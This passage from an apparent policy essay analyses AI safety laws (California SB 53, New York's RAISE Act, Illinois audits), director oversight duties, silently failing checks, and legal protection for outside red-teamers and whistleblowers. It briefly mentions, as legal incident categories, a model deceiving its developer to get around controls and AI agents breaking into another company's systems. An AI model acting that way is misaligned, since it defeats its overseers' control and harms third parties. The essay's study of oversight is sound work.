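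SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, but the state sets no minimum for the tests. How much testing a developer must do therefore depends largely on what it promised, and a cautious lawyer might advise promising little. The law also requires quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally. A developer that made no assessment would have no summary to send, though it would probably be breaking its framework, which has to cover internal use.

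| Law | In force | Does it require inspection? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | August 2025 | Not of individual items | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | August 2025 | Yes, including adversarial testing | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California AB 2013 | January 2026 | Only to answer "no" safely | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | As much as the developer's framework promises | $1 million |
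| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As much as the developer's framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Outside audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's SB 53, but its period for reporting incidents starts sooner. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a New York developer has 72 hours from learning facts that would support a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. A manager in New York therefore can't postpone the report by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. But the developer still has to learn the facts, so in both states the reporting period doesn't start for an incident recorded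 only in logs that nobody reads.

Both states also define such incidents narrowly. Most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could fall outside that definition.

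Legislators weakened both laws before they took effect. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York made the same cut for first violations and lowered its maximum for repeat violations, originally $30 million, to $3 million. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of one year's total. Under Hand's formula, a fine that small would lead to little extra testing on its own.

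New York at least seems to be preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit on 17 November, and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A New York State Senate bill would have the state set minimum standards for the frameworks, which would address the problem of developers promising too little.

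Illinois is the only state to have required outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the rules, which apply from January 2028. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show it everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

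The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work, but does not have to test the model. If a framework promises a weak hacking test and the developer runs it as promised, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

Federal law may replace these state rules before Illinois's first audits take place. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care could bring back Hand's question of which precautions a reasonable developer would take. The answer wouldn't depend on what the developer had promised, as it does under a framework.

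### What directors have to ask

Company law puts some pressure on directors to keep themselves informed. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over improper payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen, a judge in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it.

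Shareholders rarely win these cases, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of a strong one. Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to tell directors about such reports. The court allowed the suit to go ahead. An AI company whose board had no arrangement for hearing about dangerous test results would be in a similar position, at least if safety were as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

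Of all these rules, *Caremark* is the closest to willful blindness, because it holds directors liable for deliberately avoiding bad news. It also requires the least inspection. Even a poor reporting system is enough if directors set it up honestly, and they don't have to inspect any data themselves. Any damages normally go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

SB 53 makes it harder for directors to stay uninformed. Large developers must let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they don't have to share a report with any officer or director accused in it. A director who gets such a report and does nothing can hardly claim later to have had no warning, and a shareholder could use the report as evidence that the director consciously ignored the reporting system.

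### Checks that always pass

Whenever a rule requires a check, the check may find nothing because it doesn't work. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes measurements that look normal while the system they measure is failing. In one example, the British Post Office's Horizon software produced false accounting shortfalls from 1999 onwards. The Post Office logged and audited the figures, but its auditors treated the software's output as correct, and prosecutors wrongly charged more than 700 people who ran local branches.

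The same thing can happen during model training. A one-line mistake in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, made some of its calculations wrong for entire training runs. The usual progress measures kept improving, so nothing looked wrong until a contributor compared the code with another developer's published specification.

Bajaj classes 53% of 36 publicly documented failures of deployed systems as silent, meaning that no alarm went off. That share is only a rough guide, because the incidents are not a random sample and some of Bajaj's categories count as silent by definition. The paper more usefully distinguishes failures that no available signal could have revealed from those that a known check would have caught if anyone had installed it. It is fair to blame a company only for the second kind, and only if it had some reason to install the check.

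A company can test its own checks by planting examples. It could put 100 harmless test files into its data pipeline, add their fingerprints to the scanner's list, and count how many the scanner catches. If it catches only 60, a clean result means little. Publishing that count would also help distinguish a company with clean data from one with a broken scanner.

Without such tests, a check can increase a company's deniability. A certificate from an auditor who sees only a summary of test results would be worth about as much as the letter from Pentalpha's uninformed lawyer, but it would look more convincing in court than no certificate. Illinois's rule on access partly guards against this, but a developer still chooses its auditor, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A draft federal law described by DLA Piper (2026) might help by having the government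 license and oversee the auditors.

Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear operators similarly followed formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the country's nuclear governance. As a remedy, they propose making companies document how they deal with emerging risks, but a company can treat that as another form to fill in.

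A simpler safeguard is to make companies report what a check could have missed. A company that opened 10,000 random pictures and found no abuse images would have to add that there may be up to 1.8 million left in the data. An executive who had signed that statement would find it much harder to claim ignorance afterwards than one who had signed "We reviewed the data and found no abuse images."

### Letting other people look

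A company has less control over what it learns if outsiders can test its models without permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for the test prompts they send. Universities or non-profits could vet applicants to keep out people who merely claim to be researchers, or developers could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

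According to the paper, some researchers without this protection choose milder subjects, such as text instead of shocking pictures, and some share their findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so they show that fear of the companies affects some research, but they don't show how much.

Unlike the PROACTIV bill's liability shield, which would protect companies that search their own data, a safe harbour for outsiders doesn't depend on the company wanting to know. A developer can decline to commission a test, but once a researcher has run one and sent in the results, the developer must either read them or take a deliberate step to avoid them, as Cox did when it set its software to delete infringement notices unread.

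The proposal covers only models that a company has already released, and outside researchers usually can't see the training data or the models' internal workings. Employees are the best source of information about what outsiders can't see. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and Illinois will have a similar rule from January 2027. If a Californian employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

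These protections have gaps. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. It would therefore not obviously help an employee in the position Tomek Korbak described after OpenAI fired him. It also covers only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably excludes an engineer who finds stolen patient photographs in a training set, although California's general whistleblower law may still apply. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. AI companies often hire contractors to label data and set up tests, so the bill leaves out some of the people most likely to see a problem.
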